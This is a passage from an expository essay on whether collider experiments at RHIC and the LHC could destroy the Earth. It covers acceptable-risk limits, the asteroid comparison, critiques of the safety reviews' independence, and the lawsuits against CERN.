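Theoretical estimates can also be small enough, such as the 2×10⁻³⁵ chance that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet, but only for someone who trusts the theory to that degree. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety argument may itself be wrong. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the argument can meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster is below one in a trillion even when the argument is wrong. That seems hard to show without a second, independent argument.

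### Would such limits forbid everything?

If every activity had to show that its chance of ending the world was below 10⁻¹⁵, very little might pass. Calogero observed that nothing can meet a demand for zero risk, since even a breath has a nonzero chance of ending the world. He would probably advise approving a worthwhile project if its risk was reliably below one in a trillion a year, a figure he based on the natural danger from asteroids. With six billion people, that is 0.006 expected deaths a year. This limit is a thousand times looser than Kent's limit for people now alive.

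Calogero also saw that the acceptable risk from one project depends on how many similar projects there might be. A risk of one in a trillion may be acceptable for a huge machine that only a few laboratories can build. But if each of six billion people could do something equally risky, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 0.6% a year, and humanity would last less than two centuries on average. He was thinking of small-scale experiments in genetic engineering.

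Kent was wary of assuming that strict limits would make life unliveable. Regulators already used limits of one in a million, and he thought that careful work could make the risk from a particular mechanism many orders of magnitude smaller. His limits applied only to specific, recognised ways of causing a catastrophe, so nobody would have to prove that everyday activities such as breathing were safe. He thought that if a consistent policy turned out to be impossible, people should reconsider it then, using real examples. He accepted that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen.

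Kent also considered whether people care too much about survival when they set policy. Many people climb mountains or smoke because they value other things more than a long life, and perhaps humanity could reasonably make the same choice. He thought this arguable. But people who agree on very little else mostly agree that deaths matter, and he saw no comparable agreement on any other basis for a policy about extinction. A laboratory would also be making the choice for everyone, unlike a climber who chooses to risk his own life.

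### What the physics is worth

So far the calculation has included only harm, but RHIC was also going to produce knowledge, which might justify a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable. Kent thought this objection partly fair. It doesn't make the supernova bound acceptable, because the judgement that RHIC mustn't kill 120 people already takes the benefits into account. But it does weaken the case for 10⁻¹⁵.

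Basic physics could easily have a greater than 10⁻¹⁵ chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. It could also lead to unforeseen harm. At probabilities this small, an experiment's expected value depends on guesses about remote benefits and harms, which nobody can make reliably. The comparison with 120 deaths avoids this problem, because people can judge whether they would accept 120 deaths without working out the value of every possible discovery. Kent added that benefits can at most justify a risk, whereas RHIC's defenders had claimed the risk was negligible.

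In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge and legal scholar, covered asteroids, accelerator disasters, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's review, *The Big One* (2007), Posner argued that all four deserved a stronger response than they were getting and could be assessed using a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis.

Kapusta reports that Posner cited Dar and colleagues' conclusion that the annual chance of strangelets from RHIC destroying the Earth was below one in five million, and thought this might be unacceptably high. It was their most pessimistic bound, for a strangelet that consumes the Earth slowly. If the real risk were that high, expected deaths would be 1,200 a year. The Harvard Crimson half-jokingly described Posner's risk as 600 people swallowed by a strangelet sometime in the next decade, which corresponds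 to a total chance of one in ten million.

A cost-benefit analysis also needs a dollar value for the loss of everyone, and the result then depends almost entirely on the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six billion lives is worth a million dollars. If the chance of losing them all is one in five million a year, the expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, enough to rule out a collider that costs hundreds of millions to build. At Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the expected loss is six dollars a year. Raising the value of a life tenfold, or counting some future generations, changes these figures far less than the choice between the two probabilities. Treating an upper bound as the actual probability therefore builds the pessimistic answer into the analysis.

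The physicists who answered Posner mostly disputed the probability. *The Harvard Crimson* asked experimental high-energy physicists at Harvard whether his calculations were on target, and all of them said no. Kapusta was more sympathetic and called Posner's perspective legitimate. He meant his lottery comparison to explain what "one in five million" meant in this setting. He described the odds as "tiny but not zero" and asked whether they were acceptable when the consequences could be so devastating, but he did not answer the question. He concluded that physicists should learn to communicate better with the public. That would help, but people who understood the number would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

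Judging catastrophes one at a time also creates an economic problem. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth its cost when considered alone. This complicates Posner's larger programme of responding to four dangers at once. It is a weaker objection to cancelling a collider, which would save money as well as sacrifice knowledge.

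### Why the reviewers set no limit

Jaffe and colleagues had declined to name an acceptable limit. They needed one less than Kent did, because they thought that theory alone excluded a dangerous strangelet, and a risk that is effectively zero falls below any limit anyone might choose. They were also physicists whom Brookhaven had asked about physics, and how much danger the public should bear is a different kind of question. They had no agreed standard to apply, since according to Kent nobody had seriously examined what it should be.

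The reviewers' choice not to state an acceptable limit was more defensible than the first version of their review, in which they had called a bound of one in 10,000 comfortable. But Brookhaven still had to decide whether to run the collider, and running it meant treating the risk as acceptable whether or not anyone stated a limit. Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on limits in advance, so that nobody could adjust the standard to suit an experiment that was already built.

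*LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, a post on the website LessWrong that summarises an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere a genuine discussion of risk and the RHIC review a work of public relations. The contrast is fair to the first version of the review, with its talk of comfortable margins, but less fair to the revised version, which set out the gaps in its own bounds much as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had admitted the weak points in theirs. The Los Alamos report didn't name an acceptable risk either.

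The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson took nearly the opposite view from the reviewers about what would reassure people. In a December 1999 commentary in *Nature*, which Calogero quotes at length, they judged most of the conditions for a strangelet disaster unlikely, but wrote that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears of this total disaster".

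Glashow and Wilson were reassured by the cosmic-ray bounds. They quoted the first RHIC review's claim that these bounds gave "ample reassurance", did not discuss Dar and colleagues' criticism of the Moon argument, and concluded that it was good to know someone had bothered to calculate the risks. Five months later the reviewers dropped that claim from their revised paper and relied instead on theory, the kind of argument Glashow and Wilson had said was not enough.

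## Whether natural hazards make an imposed risk acceptable

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN looked to nature for the limit that the reviewers hadn't set. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, and everyone lives with that danger, so perhaps a collider is acceptable if it is less dangerous than asteroids. This resembles the cosmic-ray argument because it also compares the laboratory with nature. But such a comparison can have at least three different uses:

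- The evidential use: natural collisions have done no visible harm, so the process is probably harmless.
- The marginal use: even if the process is dangerous, nature sets it off so often that the laboratory adds almost nothing to the danger.
- The baseline use: a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks people already live with.

A marginal argument, which compares an experiment's risk with the natural risk, is easy to confuse with an evidential argument, which infers safety from the world's survival. *Doomsday odds calculated*, a Discover magazine item about Tegmark and Bostrom's work, moves from the first to the second. It reports a finding that cosmic rays are much more likely than an experiment to cause a disaster, which could be true even if disasters were common. The item then reports the inference that we should be safe because the world still exists.

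Using cosmic rays as evidence requires no moral premise. It sets a limit on a probability, and people can agree on that limit while disagreeing about how much danger is acceptable. Calogero noted that it can also cover dangers nobody has studied in detail. For example, ordinary protons and neutrons might bind more tightly than usual if every pair had a large relative angular momentum, and a lump of such matter might start converting the nuclei around it. Calogero thought this implausible and couldn't say what would keep the conversion going. A cosmic-ray bound wouldn't depend on those details if a lump made by a cosmic ray would do as much harm as one made in a laboratory.

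### Adding to a danger that already exists

The marginal use works very well for vacuum decay at RHIC. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have occurred in our past light cone over some ten billion years, an average of 10³⁷ a year. RHIC was planned to produce about 2×10¹⁰ gold collisions a year. If iron is a fair substitute for gold, RHIC raised the rate of possibly dangerous collisions by about two parts in 10²⁷.

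If the vacuum were so fragile that a bubble of vacuum decay reached the Earth once in a billion years on average, running RHIC forever would bring forward the expected date of the Earth's destruction by less than a ten-billionth of a second. This calculation doesn't treat our survival as evidence, so the observer selection effect can't weaken it.

The margin is much less secure for lead collisions at the LHC. If heavy nuclei in cosmic rays are as rare as Okun allowed, our past light cone contains only about 3×10²⁰ comparable collisions, or 3×10¹⁰ a year. The LHC's planned heavy-ion collisions, spread over ten years, would add about 2×10¹⁰ a year, an increase of two-thirds. The marginal use would then give little reassurance. The evidential use would still be reassuring, because the absence of a catastrophe in ten billion years of natural collisions limits the risk to about one in two billion.

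The argument that a collider adds little to the natural risk can fail completely for strangelets and black holes, because those from a collider might be slow enough to do harm that the fast ones from cosmic rays could not. If only the collider makes the kind that can harm the Earth, the far greater number made in nature doesn't show that the added risk is small.

Evidence from distant stars doesn't support the marginal use of the cosmic-ray argument, which holds that a collider adds little to a danger people already live with. If a white dwarf has trapped thousands of black holes and survived, that is evidence that such holes are harmless, because harmful ones would have left visible damage. This is enough for the evidential use. But the marginal use requires natural collisions that already endanger us, and the destruction of a distant white dwarf would never have threatened the Earth.

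### The asteroid test

The baseline use of natural hazards is a moral claim about which risks people may impose on others. It doesn't require any physical connection between the natural danger and the imposed one. A strangelet and an asteroid have little in common except that either might kill everyone, so the frequency of asteroid impacts can't show how likely a collider is to make a strangelet.

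Kent uses the term "argument of dominant risk" for a family of arguments, the broadest of which is that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than existing risks, including man-made ones such as nuclear war. In a narrower version, the comparison is only with unavoidable natural risks, and in more cautious versions the new risk must be very small by comparison. The narrower version is easier to defend, because under the broad one, carelessness with nuclear weapons would make carelessness with colliders more acceptable.

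The limit is based on asteroids because a large impact is the greatest known natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well. Kent, citing a 1994 paper by Clark Chapman and David Morrison, puts the chance that an asteroid 10 km across will hit the Earth at 10⁻⁸ a year. Such an impact would very probably cause a mass extinction, which might well include humans. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive lowers the figure by up to a factor of ten. The asteroid test therefore sets the limit for an artificial extinction risk at around 10⁻⁹ a year.

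According to Kent, several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed versions of this test as a possible justification for the strangelet bounds. He cites a Brookhaven memo to T. Ludlam and the laboratory's director, Marburger, dated 17 February 2000, only months before RHIC's first collisions.

With six billion people, the asteroid limit allows six expected deaths a year. It is a million times looser than Kent's own limit of 10⁻¹⁵, but most of the strangelet bounds still exceed it. The main supernova bound is 2×10⁻⁹ a year, twice the asteroid limit, and the slow-catastrophe version is 200 times the limit. The Moon bound based on iron collisions at RHIC's energy is 1,000 times the limit. Only the Moon bound based on iron collisions at the AGS's energy is well below it, at 2×10⁻¹² a year. The main supernova bound would also pass if the test used the full impact rate of 10⁻⁸,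 so whether it passes depends on how likely people are to survive an impact.

### The case for the test

Kent reports that many thoughtful people find some version of the argument reasonable. One reason is that a society that tolerates a 10⁻⁹ yearly chance of extinction from asteroids seems inconsistent if it cancels an experiment over a smaller chance of the same outcome. People who spend their time reducing a tiny risk also can't spend it on larger ones, and cancelling the experiment wouldn't make anyone perfectly safe. If there has to be a cut-off, the asteroid rate has the advantage that a laboratory can't adjust it to suit itself.

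Radiation protection offers a precedent. Weinberg and Howard Adler proposed in 1978 that people shouldn't worry about a man-made exposure if it is small compared with the natural one, and Weinberg later defended this rule in *Science and Its Limits*. Adler suggested a cut-off equal to the standard deviation of natural background radiation, about 20 millirems a year, a fifth of the average. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the same figure as its standard for exposure from the entire radiochemical fuel cycle. *Future of Radiation Protection* (2018), a paper from the German-Swiss association Fachverband für Strahlenschutz, similarly argues that reducing single sources of exposure far below the unavoidable natural dose "wastes resources" and makes people more afraid.

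But Weinberg's rule compares the same kind of exposure from two sources. Background radiation affects people much as reactor radiation does, and humanity has survived it, so he reasoned that its effects can't be very severe. His argument therefore draws on the evidential and marginal uses as well as the baseline one. The asteroid comparison offers no such reassurance, because a 10 km impact would clearly be harmful and surviving between impacts is not evidence about strangelets.

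Weinberg also considered treating accidents with an estimated probability below about 10⁻⁹ a year as acts of God. This happens to match the asteroid limit, but he was discussing who should compensate the victims of a nuclear accident, a question that would not arise after human extinction because there would be no survivors.

Limited attention is a good reason not to investigate every conceivable danger, but a weaker reason to accept one that physicists have already investigated. Anyone who can show that a collider's risk is below 10⁻⁹ a year has already done most of the investigation and still has to decide whether to switch the collider on.

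People can consistently treat equal risks differently if one is much harder to avoid. Preventing an asteroid impact could take telescopes, spacecraft and years of warning, whereas a laboratory can remove its risk by leaving the collider off. A society could reasonably accept a danger that is hard to reduce and refuse a smaller one that is easy to avoid. How much it would lose by giving up RHIC depends on the value of the physics, not on the risk from asteroids.

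### Avoidable and unavoidable risks

Kent sympathised with people who find the argument irrational. He asked why a risk that may be distressingly high should justify taking another that people could easily avoid. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years whatever anyone does. He imagined an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had not chosen to accept the extra risk, and that defended itself by arguing that these deaths were negligible compared with natural deaths. About 55 million people a year were dying at the time, so the industry would have added less than 0.02%. It could therefore claim to pass even a strict version of the test that requires the new risk to be very small compared with the natural one, but few people would accept that defence.

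Supporters of the test would abandon its comparison with nature if they replied that 10,000 deaths is a great many, while the asteroid limit allows only six expected deaths a year. They would be treating six as small enough in its own right and would have to explain why, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

The test also assumes that people can't avoid the asteroid risk, or that it is small enough to tolerate even if they can. Kent pointed out in 2003 that scientists were already seriously considering countermeasures. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and changed its orbit. An asteroid 10 km across would be far harder to divert because it would have more than 200,000 times the mass. Still, people can no longer assume that the danger is beyond their control.

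If people gained control over the risk of asteroid impacts, the asteroid test would give odd results. If better detection and deflection cut that risk a hundredfold, the test would allow colliders only a hundredth as much risk as before, although the colliders hadn't changed. If astronomers instead discovered that impacts were ten times as common as they had thought, the test would allow colliders ten times as much risk, even though humanity would already be in more danger than previously believed.

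### Sheer size and naturalness

In *Fallacies of risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, named ten common mistakes in arguments about risk. The asteroid test comes close to at least two of them.

The sheer size fallacy is to conclude that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than another risk they accept. Curry (2013), in *Fallacies of risk*, reprinted much of Hansson's essay on her climate blog. In one example, which fits the asteroid test almost exactly, someone tells the public to accept a technology because its risks are smaller than the risk of being hit by a meteorite. Hansson objected that nobody is choosing between the technology and the meteorite. A comparison of risks can directly guide a decision only when it covers the available options, such as two pesticides that could do the same job.

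Leaving RHIC switched off would not have changed the chance of an asteroid impact. Brookhaven's real options were to run it as planned, do more theoretical work first, start with more cautious experiments, or not run it at all. Hansson added that people usually accept a risk as part of a package that includes its benefits, not by itself. People have lived with the risk of asteroids mostly because they had no choice, so their doing so doesn't show how much risk they would accept in return for studying quark-gluon plasma.

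Curry observed that it is also a mistake to reject a risk merely because people have rejected a smaller one elsewhere. Kent's comparison with nuclear waste is open to this objection, since nobody was choosing between RHIC and a waste site. Still, it is a better comparison than the asteroid test, because nobody decides the rate of asteroid impacts, while the rules for nuclear waste reflect a decision about how much danger some people may impose on others. Those rules are therefore some evidence of the standard a society wants.

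The fallacy of naturalness is to assume that something is acceptable because it is natural. In *Naturalness*, Birnbacher describes a related "naturalness bonus", by which people fear natural hazards less than man-made ones and tolerate them more, even preventable ones. This may explain some of the asteroid test's appeal. But if people tolerate asteroids because they are natural, that tolerance doesn't carry over to a collider, and if being natural makes no difference, there is no special reason to take the limit from nature.

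The same issue comes up in radiation protection. Wade Allison argued that people should accept drastically higher doses, partly by comparing them with natural background radiation. Hansson (2011), in *Radiation protection*, replied that this argument and three others were fallacious, and defended the traditional practice of weighing risks against benefits.

That practice includes the justification principle. Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Lars Persson explain in the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical problems in radiation protection* (2001) that anyone who adds to people's exposure must always justify it by its benefits. This applies even to a dose that is small compared with the natural background. By the same standard, Brookhaven would have had to justify any risk from RHIC by the collider's expected benefits to people, however often asteroids hit the Earth.

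### Who imposes the risk and who benefits

Hansson (2000) argued in *Seven Myths of Risk* that risks don't simply exist but are "taken, run, or imposed". Nobody is responsible for the existence of a dangerous asteroid, though governments may be responsible for failing to look for it. If a collider is dangerous, people are in danger because someone decided to run it, and they can reasonably ask that person for a justification. In Hansson's example, someone risks a life to earn a fortune for himself, and it makes a big difference whether the life is his own. He thought experts tend to discuss how large a risk is, while the public often objects to risking a calamity at all. Comparing the size of two risks doesn't answer that objection.

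He also criticised the practice of weighing total risks against total benefits without asking who gets which. A polluting factory in Sweden might benefit the whole country while the people living near it bear all the health risk. The worst dangers people feared from RHIC were more evenly spread, because they would have killed everyone. The benefits were spread less evenly, since physicists got an experiment they wanted very much and most of the six billion people who shared the risk had probably never heard of it.

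Calogero described a possible disaster whose risk would also be unevenly distributed. If large strangelets tended to split into smaller, stable ones, a runaway reaction might stop after causing a nuclear explosion. He called this speculation far-fetched, but if it happened, people living near the laboratory would bear most of the harm. A comparison with the risk of human extinction would not account for their greater risk.

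Hansson proposed that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk of harm by other people's actions. Other considerations can override this right, but he thought they should do so, with rare exceptions, only when the exposure is in the person's own interest. Whoever imposes a risk therefore has to justify exposing each particular person to it, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

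Applied strictly, this right would let one person who gained nothing from RHIC block it, however small the risk. It would probably also block many roads and power stations. A looser version is more plausible. People expose each other to small risks all the time, for example by driving, and nearly everyone benefits from being free to do so. Physics might be part of the same exchange if its discoveries eventually help everybody. That would be a serious argument for running a collider, but it would depend on the benefits of physics and would not need the asteroid test.

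Shrader-Frechette and Persson suggested that consent and compensation might make up for an unfair share of radiation risk. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, and people cannot opt out of a risk to the whole planet. Asking six billion people individually is impossible, so any consent to a collider would have to come through governments or other representatives.

### If a death counts the same whatever its cause

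Many utilitarians would say that these distinctions matter only if they affect how much harm people suffer. The Fachverband für Strahlenschutz takes a similar position on radiation, arguing that only a person's total dose matters. The utilitarian view is attractive because someone killed by a strangelet loses no more than someone killed by an asteroid. A government that spent heavily on a tiny man-made risk and ignored a larger natural one might also let more people die.

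But this view doesn't support the asteroid test. Suppose asteroids pose a 10⁻⁹ yearly risk of killing everyone and a collider adds another 10⁻⁹. Expected deaths among six billion people then rise from six a year to twelve. The additional six would be just as bad if there were no asteroid risk, so that risk makes no difference to the choice. A utilitarian would ask instead whether the collider's benefits are worth six expected deaths a year.

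The view does affect how people should spend money on safety. Money that could reduce either danger should go wherever it would prevent more expected deaths, which might well be asteroid defence. A laboratory might even offset its risk by paying to reduce the asteroid danger by the same amount. Everyone would then be as safe as before, but a utilitarian would still prefer to pay for asteroid defence and leave the collider off unless the physics was worth the added risk. Someone who cares about consent could object that the laboratory had no right to make the exchange for everyone else.

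The natural risk does matter if future generations count, because an accident destroys less of the future when a natural disaster would probably have ended humanity soon anyway. With a constant natural risk of 10⁻⁴ a year and no other dangers, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, compared with a billion years at 10⁻⁹. This is a reason to set stricter limits on artificial risks when natural ones are smaller, as the asteroid test requires.

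However, it doesn't justify setting the two risks equal. If a collider ran for one year with a 10⁻⁹ chance of killing everyone, and humanity could otherwise expect another billion years, the expected loss would be one year of humanity's future. With the population and lifespan that Kent assumed, that is about 100 million future lives. Anyone who gives those lives equal weight would need a limit far below the asteroid rate.

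## Who assessed the risk and who authorised it

No regulator was responsible for deciding whether the colliders at Brookhaven and CERN could destroy the planet. Each laboratory chose physicists to assess the risk, received their report and went ahead. People who distrusted the conclusion could publish a criticism or go to court, and some did both.

### The review bodies

Four groups of physicists reviewed the danger at the laboratories' request.

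| Review | Who asked for it | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJSW, 1999 (revised 2000) | Brookhaven's director, John Marburger | Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe (MIT), Jack Sandweiss (Yale), Frank Wilczek (Institute for Advanced Study) | Examine the disaster scenarios for RHIC |
| LHC Safety Study Group, 2003 | CERN's director-general | Jean-Paul Blaizot (Saclay), John Iliopoulos (École Normale Supérieure), Jes Madsen (Aarhus), Graham Ross (Oxford), Peter Sonderegger (CERN), Hans Specht (Heidelberg) | Study the safety of the LHC's heavy-ion collisions |
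| LSAG, 2008 | CERN's management | John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann (CERN), Igor Tkachev (Institute for Nuclear Research, Moscow) | Update the 2003 study with RHIC's results and newer theory |
| Panel of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | CERN | Peter Braun-Munzinger (GSI, Darmstadt), Matteo Cavalli-Sforza (Barcelona), Gerard 't Hooft (Utrecht), Bryan Webber (Cambridge), Fabio Zwirner (Padua) | Check LSAG's report |

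Marburger's reviewers, Jaffe and colleagues, read the literature and recent correspondence and added their own calculations. They declined to say how large a risk would be acceptable, but saw "no reason to delay the commissioning of RHIC".

CERN called the members of its 2003 group independent scientists, although one of them, Sonderegger, worked at CERN. The group considered new theories in which the LHC could make black holes, and concluded that the black holes would evaporate too quickly to be dangerous.

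According to Johnson, CERN never presented LSAG as independent. The first version of its report listed all five members under CERN's Theory Division, while the revised version lists Tkachev only under his Moscow institute. The group relied on the paper by Giddings and Mangano for black holes, so Mangano, as a member, was helping to assess his own work. Giddings worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, but CERN approved a visiting post for him in 2006, and he held it in 2009.

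The two men gave their paper to LSAG before they released it to other scientists. In May 2008 the paper and LSAG's report went to the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises CERN's governing council, and CERN published both after the committee approved them. None of the five members of the committee's panel was on CERN's staff, but one of them, Braun-Munzinger, was a senior member of ALICE, the LHC's heavy-ion experiment.

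### Authorisation at RHIC

Kent understood that the US government had let RHIC proceed partly because of the first version of the reviewers' paper, which still described weak bounds on the risk as comfortable. The reviewers withdrew those remarks shortly before the first collisions in the summer of 2000. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not ask for authorisation again or try to tell the press and the public about the change. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the unamended paper.

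A second request for approval would probably have succeeded, since the reviewers still thought that physics ruled out a disaster. But officials would have been approving an argument that relied on theory, whereas the first version had presented cosmic rays as sufficient reassurance on their own. Kent allowed that the second argument might be defensible, but people had heard the first.

Brookhaven later upgraded RHIC and extended its programme. Johnson wrote in 2016 that it had done so without a new safety assessment, and that its web page on black holes still referred readers to the 1999 report. A new assessment could have examined the later programme's gold collisions at much lower energies, which were nearer to those at which Jaffe and colleagues had thought a dangerous strangelet more likely, though still "immeasurably small" in probability. Older accelerators had already reached such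 energies, but with stationary targets, so anything they made was moving fast. The measurements of ordinary nuclei make a strangelet very implausible at any of these energies, but a short published review could have set out that reasoning.

### Reviewers with a stake

Kent objected that physicists and administrators had decided how much risk was acceptable without involving anyone who represented the public or worked professionally on risk. Nobody had agreed on a limit beforehand, so the standard was whatever seemed reasonable to the scientists the laboratory chose to consult. He warned that people might understandably see such a review as public relations for a decision already made.

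In 2010 John Ellis of LSAG told *Physics World* that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion", as Johnson reports. Ellis added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its case. He thought the result was predictable because every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument. It was less predictable than he suggested, since Giddings and Mangano had needed months to repair that argument for neutral black holes.

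Johnson complained that every major safety paper had authors with ties to the laboratories. He counted three of RHIC's four reviewers as experimenters who planned to use the machine, but the correct number seems to be two. Busza led PHOBOS, one of RHIC's original experiments, and Sandweiss worked on another, STAR, while Jaffe and Wilczek are theorists. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who wrote the separate paper on strangelets, were at CERN, where the planned lead collisions raised the same question.

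He compared LSAG to a drug company that put a medicine on sale because it had been called safe by five employees, who had relied on work by one of the five and a scientist about to join them as a visitor. The comparison is partly misleading, because drug companies do run their own safety trials. It is fair in that they must then show the data to a regulator that can refuse approval, and CERN's arrangement had no such regulator.

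Physicists sometimes answer that they love their children too. Johnson replies that nobody suspects them of accepting a large risk of killing everyone, but that they might accept a small one more readily than other people would, because they want the experiment. He cites the RHIC reviewers, who called a risk of roughly one in several thousand "comfortable". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

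Johnson's point that physicists risk their careers by raising concerns is stronger. A physicist who gives a false warning is ridiculed, and one who stops the machine can never prove that it was dangerous. If a physicist keeps quiet about a real danger, the disaster would soon leave nobody alive to blame them. Calogero thanked several colleagues in his paper on RHIC but didn't name them, because he didn't want to associate them with his views.

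But a connection to a laboratory doesn't determine what someone will say. Kent wrote the most damaging criticism of the RHIC reviews with financial support from CERN, which he acknowledged in the paper.

### The case for using insiders

Few others could have done the physics. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. Ellis thought that even a well-educated physicist from another field might struggle with Giddings and Mangano's paper, so LSAG wrote a simpler account of it. A committee of risk analysts and members of the public couldn't have checked how a black hole slows down inside a white dwarf.

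But they might have caught the misread Moon bounds in the first RHIC review, because spotting the mistake required no knowledge of quarks. The argument for specialists therefore supports including physicists on a panel, but not excluding everyone else.

The work was also open to criticism. Journal reviewers examined the main papers on strangelets and black holes, and Britain's Institute of Physics and the executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division endorsed LSAG's report. When Kent objected to the RHIC review, its authors changed it and thanked him. Plaga published his objections within seven weeks of Giddings and Mangano's paper, and they replied 19 days later, but only to one of his two arguments. Some of the critics' claims also failed under scrutiny. Rössler had misunderstood general relativity, and Plaga's brightly glowing black hole depended on extrapolating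 a disputed model very far.

CERN released the black hole papers in June 2008, and the first beams circulated in September. That left little time for others to check the papers, which reduced the value of making them public. Johnson doubted that many people had both the training and the incentive to test such a long argument at all, let alone in one summer.

CERN also avoided giving the public a numerical estimate of the risk. At a talk for colleagues in August 2008, someone in the audience praised Ellis for not using the word "probability", and he replied, "Absolutely". According to Johnson, the questioner reasoned that critics could make any probability look unacceptable by setting it against the loss of the Earth. Physicists had reason to be wary after seeing newspapers treat upper bounds as forecasts. But without a probability, or at least a bound, nobody outside CERN could compare the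 risk with any limit on acceptable risk.

### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC went to court in several countries in 2008, as the machine neared completion. In March, Walter Wagner, who had already sued unsuccessfully over RHIC, filed a case in federal court in Hawaii with Luis Sancho, who described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory". They had no lawyer. Their claim, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the US government to study the environmental effects of its major projects before they go ahead. They argued that American funding and participation made the LHC subject to the Act.

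Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September. She found that the government's part in the LHC was too small to give the court jurisdiction under the Act. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it should be settled through politics. Winning would have gained the plaintiffs only a delay, because the Act requires a study but doesn't forbid a project that the study finds dangerous.

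The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2010 for a different reason, that Wagner lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm was not such an injury. They added that the United States was only an observer on CERN's council and didn't control the collider, so if the Earth were destroyed, the US government's failure to write an environmental study would not be the cause.

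In June 2008, a plaintiff named Schröter sued CERN in a Zurich court. The court dismissed the case because CERN's treaty with Switzerland protects it from legal proceedings there. Other opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights for emergency measures to stop the LHC from starting. The court refused on 29 August 2008, twelve days before the first beams. Johnson reports that it did so in a brief email that gave no reasons.

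Schröter avoided the problem of CERN's immunity by also suing the German government. She wanted Germany to use its membership of CERN to prevent the LHC from running at full power. After lower courts refused to intervene, she complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the state was failing in its duty to protect her life.

In February 2010 the court declined to take up her complaint because she hadn't given a coherent account of how the experiments would cause the disaster. A general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. The judges wrote that even when the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth, a complainant had to show a connection that was at least hypothetically conceivable. Otherwise, anyone could block any research by warning of a suitable disaster.

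None of these rulings decided whether the LHC was safe. The American courts ruled on jurisdiction and standing, and the Swiss court on immunity. The German court came closest to the safety question because it considered what a critic has to show. Its worry about frivolous warnings was reasonable, but the burden is heavy for a member of the public because most of the people able to meet it work with CERN.

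### What a judge could do with such a case

Johnson wrote his 2009 article partly to work out what should happen if a case got past these obstacles. CERN's treaties with France and Switzerland oblige it to offer arbitration or something similar, but CERN decides what form this takes, and nobody seemed to have tried it. The treaties don't protect CERN in the United States. Johnson thought an Illinois court could hear a case because Fermilab, near Chicago, was due to handle about an eighth of the LHC's data.

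Courts rarely forbid an activity just because it might cause an accident, but he found a precedent from 1946. A railway in Kentucky asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The appeal court reversed the decision, and wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also forbid running a railway, since trains put lives at some risk. Still, the case shows that an American court can stop a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt, even when an accident is unlikely.

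A plaintiff can sometimes get a quick court order by raising "serious questions" and showing that refusing the order would do far more harm than granting it. The greater harm is easy to show when the Earth is at stake. It is harder to decide whether the questions are serious, because a judge might have as little as ten days to prepare for the hearing and couldn't realistically check the physics.

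Johnson argued that neither expert witnesses nor the US Supreme Court's tests for scientific evidence would help a court much. Nearly all the experts would have either a career that depended on particle physics or a fear of dying. One of the Supreme Court's criteria is whether an expert's theory can be tested, but the decisive test here would be to run the collider, which would destroy the court if the feared disaster happened. Another is whether most scientists in the field accept the theory. Most did accept CERN's account, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that this community had misjudged its own experiment.

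Johnson also showed that a cost-benefit calculation would settle little. Posner had estimated that RHIC would produce a net loss of $100 million, using a risk of one in ten million a year, a value of $50,000 per life and research benefits of $250 million a year. Johnson changed the value of a life to $35,000 and the benefits to $350 million a year, figures he considered just as reasonable, and the result became a gain of $1.1 billion.

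### Agencies that judge their own projects

RHIC belonged to the US Department of Energy, so CERN's immunity didn't apply. But in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson found that American law left this kind of decision to the agency that wanted the experiment. The government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has agreed to them. A 1946 law lets people claim compensation for harm caused by federal employees, but only after the harm has happened, and it excludes decisions left to an agency's discretion. Another law from the same year governs how agencies make rules and settle disputes, but barely covers experiments they run themselves. Johnson thought Congress had left this gap by accident, because it passed both laws before agencies did large-scale science.

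The gap extends well beyond colliders. NASA has launched spacecraft with plutonium power supplies, and critics feared that if one of these spacecraft broke up in the atmosphere, it could cause huge numbers of cancers. Michael Baram, a legal scholar who studied how laboratories govern research on the most dangerous pathogens, described an incident at a high-security laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control. Lightning and a cable damaged by construction work shut down the air-pressure system meant to keep germs from escaping.

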